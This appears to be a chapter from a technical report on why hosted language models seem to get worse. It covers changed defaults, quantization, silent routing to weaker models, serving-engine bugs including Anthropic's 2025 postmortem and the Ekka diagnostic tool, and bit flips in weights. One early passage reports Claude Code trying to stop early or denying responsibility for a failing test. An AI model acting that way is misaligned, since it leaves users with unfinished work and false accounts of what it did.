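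Cherny replied on Hacker News as bcherny that hiding the text changes only the display, not the reasoning. The audit's figures support him, because the estimate after Anthropic had hidden all the text was about 600 characters, slightly more than just before. He agreed that the lower default effort could have reduced the reasoning, as could adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February with Opus 4.6 and lets the model vary how much it reasons from turn to turn.

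Adaptive thinking is the better candidate for most of the decline, because file reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's report. However, the baseline starts in January and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so some of the early sessions probably ran on an older model with different weights. The published tables don't separate the models.

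The workload also changed. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but five to ten or more, spread over ten projects, in early March. His percentages imply that the baseline contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 from 8 to 23 March. The February logs also seem incomplete, since they list 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, and a prompt normally causes at least one request. The audit's estimate that the decline multiplied computing costs is based on these totals, so it deserves little weight.

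After incidents in which the model tried to stop early or deny responsibility for a failing test, Vanik wrote a script to intervene when this happened. It intervened 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the earlier zero may mean only that he hadn't installed it yet.

Anthropic's report supports the claim that the model reasoned less by default from early March. It is also consistent with a later rise in interruptions, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls between 24 March and 1 April, because the caching bug overlapped with that period. It doesn't explain the February decline, and the length limit was introduced two weeks after the logs ended. InfoQ wrote that the audit's symptoms "align closely with the three causes", but the dates fit at most two of them.

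Adaptive thinking may have caused failures that the company's report leaves out. In another comment, bcherny described five transcripts from a user who had set the effort to high. The model produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a list of software packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. bcherny suggested temporarily switching adaptive thinking off. One user in the thread said this helped enormously, but another still got poor results.

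### Lower precision, shorter context and altered tools

A provider can also quantize the model. In a simple version, a block of weights shares one step size $s$, and the software rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest step. With $b$ bits per weight,

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

If the largest weight in the block is 0.7, an 8-bit format has steps of about 0.0055 and stores 0.23 as 0.2315. A 4-bit format has steps of 0.1 and stores it as 0.2. If the block also contains one unusually large weight, such as 7, the 4-bit step becomes 1 and every weight below 0.5 is stored as 0. Engineers therefore often use small blocks or keep the largest weights in a finer format.

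The effect of rounding, like that of ordinary noise, grows with the length of the answer. If rounding changes one token in 10,000 in a way that matters, a 20-token answer has a 0.2% chance of containing such a change, while a 10,000-token coding session has a 63% chance. Many of those sessions would still succeed, because the model can try again after a failed test.

Rane's 8-bit formats hardly changed average accuracy, but Blagojevich and Sunderland tested their 4-bit models only on multiple-choice questions. Small losses on such questions are weak evidence that a coding agent would lose as little, so an operator who switches to a coarser format should also test it on long tasks.

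Context can shrink because of a counting error. When a conversation approaches the context limit, Claude Code compacts it, replacing the older parts with a summary. Anthropic's changelog lists a fix for a bug that overcounted the tokens in reasoning and tool calls, so that compaction happened too early. If a harness is set to compact at 160,000 tokens but its estimate is 25% too high, it will compact at 128,000. Short tasks would be unaffected, so operators can look for failures that begin at a certain conversation length.

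The same changelog includes a fault in the tool that runs shell commands. The tool garbled exclamation marks in some commands, including filters that use `!=` for "not equal", so the model could write a correct command and the tool would run a different one. In the scores, this looks like a model that can't write filters. An engineer who reads the session log will see a correct command followed by an error that makes no sense.

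### Routing to a weaker model

Sometimes a different model answers the request. In the invented case, suppose the rented model passes 85% of tasks, a cheaper one passes 65%, and on Tuesday a router sends a fifth of the tasks to the cheaper model. The expected score falls from 85% to 81% (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 65%), which is the drop the company saw, even though neither model has changed.

A fault of this kind disrupted the launch of GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. OpenAI had built an "autoswitcher" to choose between a quick model and one that reasons at length. The next day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the autoswitcher had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had therefore seemed "way dumber". Willison (2025) reproduces the statement, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports it.

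Altman didn't specify how many requests the fault affected, but users' comments suggest why it was so noticeable. Zvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes one person who rated GPT-5 with reasoning above o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, but considered GPT-5 without reasoning roughly equal to the older GPT-4o or slightly worse. OpenAI also adjusted the router's rule for choosing a model, so any improvement after the repair could have come from either change.

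Safety systems can also redirect requests to another model. In February 2026, a user of OpenAI's coding tool Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different. He had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex, but when he switched on detailed logs, the response record listed `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. He posted the record in the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). OpenAI's documentation page *Cyber Safety* confirms that the company rerouted requests as a precaution against misuse in cyberattacks. At the time, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool notified users when this happened.

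API customers get clearer notice. If their traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may withdraw access to the model, and requests then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. This error stops the work but makes the cause clear, whereas silent rerouting lets the work continue at lower quality.

Fallback models are now a normal part of these products. According to documentation cited in the Japanese article *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, Claude Code can switch models when the chosen one is overloaded or unavailable. If a safety classifier flags a request to the more capable Fable 5, Claude Code reruns it on the default Opus model. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* reports that Google lets paying Gemini users who reach certain limits continue with Flash-Lite, a less capable model.

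Companies that resell models do their own routing. On 20 July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that it was automatically rerouting GPT-5.3-Codex traffic because its upstream provider kept returning errors. Rerouting may send requests to a different model or to different servers running the same model, so a customer whose results got worse that day would have to find out which had happened.

A coding agent may also be designed to pass parts of a task to a cheaper model. InfoQ describes complaints that Claude Code delegates work to Haiku, Anthropic's small model, more often than users expect, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. A person using the agent directly may catch a poor result quickly, but an automated pipeline may carry it through several more steps before anything fails. The model name on the screen can also be wrong. Anthropic fixed a bug in which Claude Code kept showing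 the old name after the user switched models.

### Do providers weaken their models on purpose?

Many Claude Code users suspected that Anthropic had made its models worse to save computing power, which was in fact in short supply. On 26 March, the day of the caching change, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. It expected about 7% of users to hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. Anthropic said that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*).

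The company's early replies increased the suspicion. According to Nolan, the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Some customers felt "gaslit" when the full account appeared weeks later.

Anthropic says in its report that "we never intentionally degrade our models", and Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, said publicly on 11 April that the company doesn't do so to cope with demand. Outsiders can't fully check these statements. But if the shortage had led Anthropic to weaken the models themselves, results should also have fallen for API customers who kept their settings fixed, probably most at busy hours.

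The best-known benchmark evidence doesn't show that reconfiguration reduced capability. On 12 April, the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its hallucination test. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier run had 6 tasks and the later one 30. On the 6 tasks common to both, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from a single result that nobody had repeated.

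Nolan also cites figures from the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of the coding tasks it gave to Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This compares two different models, so it doesn't show whether either became worse after release. Dave Kennedy, the head of another security firm, reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but Nolan doesn't explain how Kennedy's team chose its tasks or whether they used the same ones each time.

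The Laurenzo audit tested whether reasoning gets shorter when the service is busy. After 8 March, the estimated median length was 589 characters during Pacific working hours and 485 from evening to early morning, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The audit then cited dips at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. as signs of heavy load, but those hours were chosen after the data had been examined. It also described 5 p.m. as the worst hour, although its table has lower values at 7 p.m. and 9 p.m.

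Rising expectations also account for some complaints about other models. Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied more than 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports that the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. At that rate, dissatisfaction would grow by less than 3 points over the seven weeks of the Claude Code incident, too slowly to explain a sudden drop.

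For Gemini, there is even less evidence of deliberate weakening. In a magazine poll that Centrum.cz describes, more than 60% of over 1,200 voters thought the assistant had become worse, but the voters were self-selected and nobody measured the models. In *Všimli ste si to aj vy, alebo Gemini hlúpne?*, Vojtek blames cost-cutting quantization but also offers no measurements.

Much of the argument depends on what counts as degrading a model. If a provider secretly served a 4-bit copy under the old name, most people would call that degradation, because the customer would get less for the same request and couldn't undo it. Lowering the default effort is different because Anthropic disclosed it and any user could switch back to high. Still, the company knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results, so its denial covers the models but not every choice about the product.

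The caching change and the length limit fall somewhere in between. Both were meant to save time or tokens, and Anthropic apparently didn't expect either to make the work worse. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that reducing delay was only an excuse for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Anthropic mentions both delay and cost in its account, but describes the cost as the user's. Outsiders can't determine the motive, and it doesn't affect the repair.

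Customers can at least protect themselves against changed defaults. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends that Codex users write the effort level into their project's settings file and, if they use the API, name a dated snapshot such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. If results get worse while both settings are still in force, a changed default for either can't be the cause.

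## Errors in the serving software

A bug in the code that runs a model can make its answers worse even when the weights are intact and nobody has chosen a weaker setting. A customer can't prevent this by fixing the effort level and naming a dated snapshot.

A mistake at any step between loading the weights and choosing the next token can spoil the output. Engineers split large models across several chips, which adds another risk because the software has to put every piece in the right place. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a bug in the serving engine SGLang that appeared when a model ran in two stages. Although the file on disk was complete, the second stage never loaded the weights of the output layer, which produces the score for each token.

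Most reported bugs in serving engines are easier to notice than a small drop in output quality. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from five engines, using reports up to December 2024. About 65% caused crashes and 13% caused unexpected output. In 102 cases the engine produced wrong tokens. The text was garbled in 37 of these and meaningless in 20, while the others involved inconsistent answers, odd lengths or endless repetition. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 705 failures reported by users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, with 61% crashes and 34% incorrect behaviour. Both studies count only failures that someone noticed and reported, so they probably understate how often faults make a model slightly worse.

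Some serving errors produce obviously wrong output. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce word sequences that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to an update that introduced kernels that gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. The faults in Anthropic's serving software in 2025 were harder to find because most answers were still good.

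### Three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025

In early August 2025 some users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three unrelated faults, which it described on 17 September in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
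|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic began to deploy the fix on 4 September |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault in token selection | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

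The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. At first it affected only 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to the load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, and unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

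The router was also "sticky": once a server had answered a request, follow-ups usually went to the same server. If the fault had affected 0.8% of requests independently, about a third of 50-request coding sessions would have contained at least one bad answer, but few would have contained more than one. With perfectly sticky routing, 0.8% of sessions would have gone entirely to the wrong servers and the rest would have been fine. The real system fell in between, since about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users could therefore reasonably report a serious decline while others saw nothing wrong.

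The TPU misconfiguration, which came from an optimization meant to make the servers faster, occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear in that context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might see an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

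The misrouting was an accidental reconfiguration, because the servers did what their settings specified but received the wrong traffic. The TPU misconfiguration and the compiler fault damaged the computation.

### How a workaround hid the compiler fault

Claude normally draws the next token at random, but only from the most probable candidates. The code adds up the probabilities, starting with the highest, until they reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and ignores the remaining tokens. This method, called top-p sampling, prevents nonsensical choices. Because a Claude model is spread across tens of chips, the software has to sort probabilities stored on different chips.

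The models compute these probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The part of a TPU that does this work is built for 32-bit numbers, so the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, can convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. The setting that allows this is on by default. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable ran at different precisions.

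A 32-bit operation ranks a token with a score of 5.01 above one with 5.00, but both scores round to 5.00 in bfloat16, so a 16-bit operation may rank the second token first. When the two operations ranked tokens differently, the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates.

Anthropic had first seen this symptom in December 2024, when its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of 0. Engineers added a workaround for that case. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the difference in precision, and on 26 August (25 August in one passage of the report) they deployed rewritten sampling code that corrected it. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

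But removing the workaround also exposed users to a fault in another operation, approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. By design, it can make small errors among the least probable candidates, which hardly matters because the sampler rarely picks them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, though, a bug made it return completely wrong results, and it could drop the most probable token.

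In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, dropping the first would raise the others to 73% and 27%, and the sampler would have to choose a token that the model had ranked lower. Dropping the top token does the most harm when the model is nearly certain. If the correct next character in a program has a probability of 99% and the serving software drops it, every remaining choice is probably an error.

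The fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic rolled the change back for Haiku 3.5, where it had first seen the fault, and then for Opus 3 after users reported matching problems. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too as a precaution. It also replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which now slowed the software much less than it once had, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. The corrected code can include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, so the repair may also have changed a few customers' results.

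### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began. Its usual checks before a release (benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group of users) missed the decline that users were reporting.

Evaluations missed the faults partly because the faults were intermittent. If 0.8% of requests were affected, a benchmark of 500 single-request tasks would contain only about four affected ones. According to Anthropic, Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could pass a task despite a bad token. An evaluation that connects directly to a correctly configured server can't detect a routing error. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

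Testing individual kernels at a single batch size also can't rule out faults that appear only at other sizes. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that faulty kernels can pass the common check of comparing a kernel's results with known correct ones on a few inputs of fixed size. A test that varied the input sizes and included boundary cases caught every faulty version in a set of 24 operations and passed every correct one. The faults imitated mistakes that language models make when they write kernels, so the perfect score may not carry over to compiler faults like Anthropic's.

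Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers lacked many of the requests they needed to reproduce the faults.

Between 26 and 28 August all three faults were active, and they affected different models on different platforms at different rates. This overlap made the reports confusing, as overlapping faults did again with Claude Code in 2026. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

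Even the company's public notices were incomplete. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed the routing and compiler faults as resolved on 9 September and said that the company was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. It didn't mention the TPU misconfiguration, which had affected Opus 4.1 and which Anthropic had rolled back a week earlier. It also stated that the compiler fault had affected Sonnet 4, whereas the later report says only that it may have. And although the notice listed the routing fault as resolved, the fix wasn't fully rolled out to Anthropic's own platform until 16 September. A customer who relied on the notice might have wrongly ruled out the routing fault as the cause of a bad answer after 9 September.

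Outsiders can't check most of this account, and Anthropic gives no measure of how much worse the affected answers were. Still, Anthropic gives specific dates, admits errors that nobody outside the company could have found, and explains why the complaints conflicted.

### Silent errors in vLLM and SGLang

Open-source engines provide more evidence, because anyone can read the bug reports and fixes. Gu and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Amazon Web Services, collected reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, in which the engine keeps answering requests and gives no warning, but its output gets worse. They found 90 cases and studied the 70 that developers had resolved. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with text that still looked normal.

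| Root cause | Share | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Framework implementation | 30.6% | Faulty logic in the engine itself, such as its handling of simultaneous work |
| Model implementation | 25.5% | Wrong architecture, parameters or prompt template |
| Kernel backend | 24.5% | Faulty arithmetic code for a particular chip |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | Harmful rounding, although the logic is correct |

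The percentages don't fit 70 cases, but they match 30, 25, 24 and 19 out of 98. The researchers apparently gave some errors more than one cause, so the table shows shares of causes rather than shares of errors.

One of the precision errors came from a running total kept in bfloat16. Just above 256, the format can store only even numbers, so 257 rounds back to 256. A total that goes up by one at a time therefore gets stuck at 256, even though the code looks right.

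A bug in the serving software vLLM reduced the performance of Google's Gemma 3, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. Most layers of Gemma 3 use only a fixed window of recent tokens, while a few use the whole text. vLLM applied the window to every layer. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, fell by nearly 30%.

The answers remained fluent. In one arithmetic problem, the subs cost $15, the chips $3 and the cookies $2. A reference implementation of the same model added these to get $20 and reached the correct total of $29. Under vLLM, the model also got the three prices right, but then wrote that 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 and gave a total of $100. A user would probably have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic.

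To find such faults, developers usually switched engine settings on and off or wrote a smaller program that reproduced the problem. They used each method in over 60% of the cases. In about half of the cases, they compared the engine with another one.

### Comparing internal values with a reference

Gu and colleagues built Ekka, a tool that automates this comparison. It runs the same prompts through the suspect engine and a trusted implementation, usually Hugging Face's Transformers library, and records the numbers that each part of the model produces. The fault probably lies where the two sets of numbers first diverge.

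The two programs rarely organize the computation the same way. For example, Transformers computes three inputs to the attention mechanism separately, whereas vLLM computes them together. Ekka uses a language model to find which parts correspond and to write code that puts their numbers into the same order and shape.

Healthy programs also round differently, so an exact match is too much to expect. Ekka therefore calculates an error ratio for each part:

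$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert_2}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert_2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $X_T$ is the suspect engine's output at low precision, and $X_R$ and $Y_R$ are the reference's outputs at low and full precision. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The numerator measures the suspect engine's total error, from rounding and any bug, and the denominator measures the reference's rounding error.

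Suppose the full-precision output is (1.000, 2.000) and the reference gives (1.003, 2.004) at low precision. The reference's rounding error is $\sqrt{0.003^2 + 0.004^2} = 0.005$. If the suspect engine gives (0.996, 2.003), its error is also 0.005, so the ratio of its error to the reference's is 1, and the engine has rounded differently but no worse. If it gives (1.030, 2.040), its error is 0.05 and the ratio is 10, which rounding alone is unlikely to explain.

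Ekka flags ratios above 1.5. In comparisons of healthy engines, 99% of the ratios fell below a value between 0.93 and 1.41, depending on the model and the engines. In nine reproduced bugs, the faulty part had a ratio between 3.13 and 1,093.75. For Gemma 3's attention mechanism, it was 17. Raising the threshold to 2.0 or 2.5 made almost no difference to the diagnoses.

An error in one part also spoils the input of every later part, so Ekka looks for the earliest point after which the ratios stay high. If successive parts have ratios of 0.9, 1.1, 8, 1.0, 17, 15 and 19, the isolated 8 probably comes from a mistake in matching the two programs, and the fault most likely begins in the part with the ratio of 17.

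The researchers tested Ekka on 17 known errors and let it name three possibly faulty parts in each attempt. The part at fault was among them in 80% of attempts, and Ekka found 88% of the errors within five attempts. On a subset of nine errors, it succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 60% and 48% for two general coding agents that had the bug report, the code and a script to reproduce the fault. A diagnosis cost about $30.

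Those 17 errors were easier to study than most. They include only 12 of the 36 errors in model code or kernels among the 70 cases, plus five newer ones. The other 24 were left out because the models were too large, the hardware was unavailable, or the errors needed unsupported features, old software or very specific conditions. Ekka also diagnosed four errors that developers hadn't yet explained, and the developers confirmed all four. But one of these has the same issue number as an error in the set of 17, so it adds no separate evidence.

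Ekka needs a correct reference and a fault that recurs reliably. The researchers consider it less suitable for failures in coordination between parts of the engine, timing problems and corrupted hardware. It would have helped little with Anthropic's routing fault, which sent requests to the wrong servers. The compiler fault would also have been difficult to diagnose with Ekka. It came and went with batch size and changed when engineers attached debugging tools, so recording the internal values might have made it disappear.

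*DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check served answers against a trusted copy of the weights while allowing for ordinary numerical variation. Providers can use it on their own traffic, but customers can use it only on open-weight models, because it requires access to the weights.

### Signs of a serving error

A serving error often appears only on certain hardware or in certain configurations. Anthropic's compiler fault occurred on TPUs but not on ordinary processors, and OpenAI's kernels failed only in certain GPU configurations. Four of the 17 errors in Ekka's test set appeared when the model was split across chips. A provider that uses several kinds of hardware should compare results for each kind separately, because an overall average can hide a fault that affects only one.

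If a request succeeds when a server processes it alone but repeatedly fails in a batch of a certain size, the kernels are a likely cause. A change in wording isn't enough to show a fault, because batch size also changes the text that healthy systems produce. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention software within one engine and got different text for 39% to 55% of prompts. The investigator has to look for more wrong answers, and for answers that change mostly from right to wrong.

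A drop that begins with a software release and disappears after a rollback is stronger evidence of a software fault. If the release contained 64 changes, engineers can narrow them to one in six tests by testing a version with half the changes and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. Each test needs enough tasks to distinguish the fault from noise, and two interacting changes can mislead the search. In Anthropic's case, the search would have led to the removal of the workaround, although the faulty operation was much older.

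The most useful test is to run the same checkpoint in another engine or on another platform. Anthropic's TPU and compiler faults didn't affect outside platforms, and misrouting on Amazon Bedrock never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A customer who ran the same tests on Bedrock and on Anthropic's own service in late August might have seen a difference if enough requests were affected.

Better results in another engine don't prove that the original engine has a bug, because engines also have different default settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same chip in several engines, with a temperature of 0 and one request at a time. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on the maths test GSM8K in Transformers but 61.9% in Ollama, a popular engine for personal computers.

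Much of that gap came from two hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start marker before the prompt, even in a mode meant to leave the prompt unchanged. It also penalized the model for repeating words, which is harmful when a calculation has to repeat the same numbers. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. These gains add up to more than the 16.6-point gap, so the two effects must overlap or depend on the exact test conditions. When Pape and colleagues repeated the comparison on a different type of GPU, the gap between engines was about the same, which also pointed to software as the cause.

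Before blaming the code, an investigator should compare the exact tokens that each engine feeds to the model, the sampling settings and the output length limits. Verma found that a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59% of one model's answers on GSM8K and lowered its score to 52%, from 93% at a limit of 1,024. Operators could spot this immediately by recording why each answer stopped.

The comparison can also miss a real bug. Liu and colleagues found eight cases in which a conversion tool produced a faulty model file without warning. An operator who copies such a file to another machine will copy the fault too, so the test should start from the developer's original checkpoint.

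A failing chip can also produce errors that disappear when the model runs on another machine. A software fault should appear on every machine with the same hardware, software version, settings and workload. If only one of those machines gives wrong answers, its hardware is the more likely cause.

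## Damaged weights and faulty hardware

A single faulty machine may have a corrupt copy of the weights or a processor that miscalculates. Engineers can often tell which by reloading the weights, restarting the machine or moving the model to another machine.

### Where the damage sits

An interrupted download can leave a checkpoint incomplete, and a storage fault can change some of its bits. The server then reads the same wrong numbers every time it loads the file. If engineers copy the damaged file to another machine, the model has the same fault there. Replacing the file with a fresh copy of the original fixes the problem.

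A weight can also change after loading. A server reads the weights into its GPUs' memory and may use them for weeks. If a bit changes in that time, every later request on that machine uses the wrong weight until someone reloads the weights. If engineers save a new checkpoint from that memory, they can make the error permanent.

A processor can also produce wrong results when the weights are correct. A brief disturbance, such as a particle of radiation hitting the chip, corrupts one calculation and is gone by the next request. A chip with a physical defect keeps making errors after a restart.

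| Damage | After a reload | After a restart | On another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt checkpoint | Remains | Remains | Remains if the machine gets the same copy |
| Weight changed in memory | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Defective memory chip | May return, perhaps in another weight | May return | Gone |
| Defective processor | Remains | Remains | Gone |

Silent data corruption is a hardware error that produces a wrong value without raising an alarm. It is hard to find because the server keeps responding as usual.

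### What one flipped bit does

Hardware usually corrupts a number by flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and the effect depends on which bit it is. The bfloat16 format, or bf16, has one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that encode a number $e$, and seven fraction bits that encode a number $f$:

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{128}\right)$$

A weight of 0.015625 is $2^{-6}$, so $e$ is 121, or 01111001 in binary, and $f$ is 0.

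| Bit that flips | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.015747 | Grows by 0.8% |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.023438 | Grows by 50% |
| Sign bit | −0.015625 | Changes sign |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.007813 | Halves |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.25 | Grows 16-fold |
| Second-highest exponent bit | $2^{-70}$ | Becomes practically zero |
| Highest exponent bit | $2^{122}$, about $5 \times 10^{36}$ | Swamps every other number in the sum |

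Nearly all of a model's weights are smaller than 2, so their highest exponent bit is 0. If that bit flips, the weight grows by a factor of $2^{128}$, or becomes infinite or invalid if it was between 1 and 2. No other single flip can raise such a weight to 2 or more. One bit in 16 is therefore dangerous almost anywhere in the model. Flips in the other 15 usually do little, because each result is a sum over thousands of weights.

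Experiments show the same pattern in float16, an older 16-bit format with five exponent bits. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit at a time in the values that a small Microsoft model calculated while processing its prompt. Without faults, the model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions was 84%. Accuracy fell to about 63% when they flipped the highest exponent bit, but stayed above 80% when they flipped any other bit.

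Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from bit flips in quantized integers, followed by float16, float32 and bf16. In float16, the worst flip multiplies a small weight by 65,536, far less than in bf16. Float32 has as many exponent bits as bf16 but twice as many bits in total, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the most damaging bit.

A bit flip in an 8-bit integer format can change a weight by at most about the largest value in its block. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which describes a tool for locating corrupted weights inside a model, states that quantization makes flips more harmful because each bit represents a larger share of the number. Both claims can be true, because a typical flip changes an 8-bit weight more than a bf16 weight, but the worst flip changes it far less. However, the weights in a block share a step size that is usually stored as a floating-point number,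 and a bad flip there would corrupt the whole block.

### Single weights that a model can't do without

A few weights are critical because of their position. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, which is about as good as guessing. When they zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy fell by less than one point. A bit flip can also reduce a weight to almost zero, as with the $2^{-70}$ in the table.

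This "super weight" sits in an early layer, where it multiplies a value that is already large. Connections that bypass each layer carry the enormous product unchanged through the rest of the network. Among other things, the weight lowers the probability of common words such as "the". Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its first choice was "the", at 9%. Restoring the product by hand recovered only about 40% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

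Yu and colleagues found between one and six such weights in each model they listed. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models, and all five collapsed. In five others they zeroed the two largest weights they could find, and nothing happened. This second test doesn't establish their conclusion that the phenomenon isn't universal, because they chose the weights by size. The original method located weights by the spikes they cause, so those five models may have critical weights that the search missed.

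Multiple-choice tests can understate the damage to a model, because a model can often still pick the best of four given answers when it can no longer write an answer itself. In the same study, zeroing two weights made OLMo-7B thousands of times worse at predicting ordinary text, but its score on a four-way multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. In one such model, Huang and colleagues found that flipped weights did less harm than in an ordinary model, because most of the experts were idle at any moment. But an error in the router, which holds less than 0.1% of the weights, could severely reduce the model's performance. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* also identifies a very small number of experts that are crucial to the model.

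### How damage appears in the output

Damaged weights can produce anything from a plausible mistake to gibberish. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of small open models and sorted the bad answers by type. At low error rates, most bad answers were fluent but had faulty reasoning. At higher rates, answers to maths problems began to mix English with Chinese or to stop early, and then turned into meaningless tokens. The change was abrupt in programming tasks, where all the corrupted answers were meaningless above an error rate of one bit in a billion.

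A model with 7 billion weights in bf16, a 16-bit format, has 112 billion bits. At an error rate of one per billion bits, about 112 bits are wrong, and about seven of those are the highest exponent bit of a weight. At the lowest rate in the study, one per trillion, most copies of the model would contain no errors. Some of the faulty reasoning that the researchers counted at that rate was therefore probably not caused by bit errors.

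An 8-bit model survived far more errors. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on a very small model with 3 wrong bits in every 10,000, or a couple of hundred thousand per trial. Most copies still predicted text about as well as before, but 26 collapsed. For some of those 26, the researchers replayed the errors one at a time and found single bits that could cause the collapse alone.

Averages over many trials hide this split between harmless and ruinous errors. When Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit per trial in three models, average accuracy on a programming test was between 37% and 42%, depending on the kind and timing of the fault, compared with 42% without faults. A few ruinous flips could explain a drop that small. If one flip in 16 ruined every answer and the rest did nothing, the average would fall to just under 40%, but no individual server would show a small loss.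 A moderate, steady drop is therefore weak evidence of a flipped weight.

Altered weights harmed long answers more than one-off calculation errors did, because the model reuses the wrong weight for every token. The weight stayed wrong for only one answer in these trials, but on a real server it would affect every user until the next reload.

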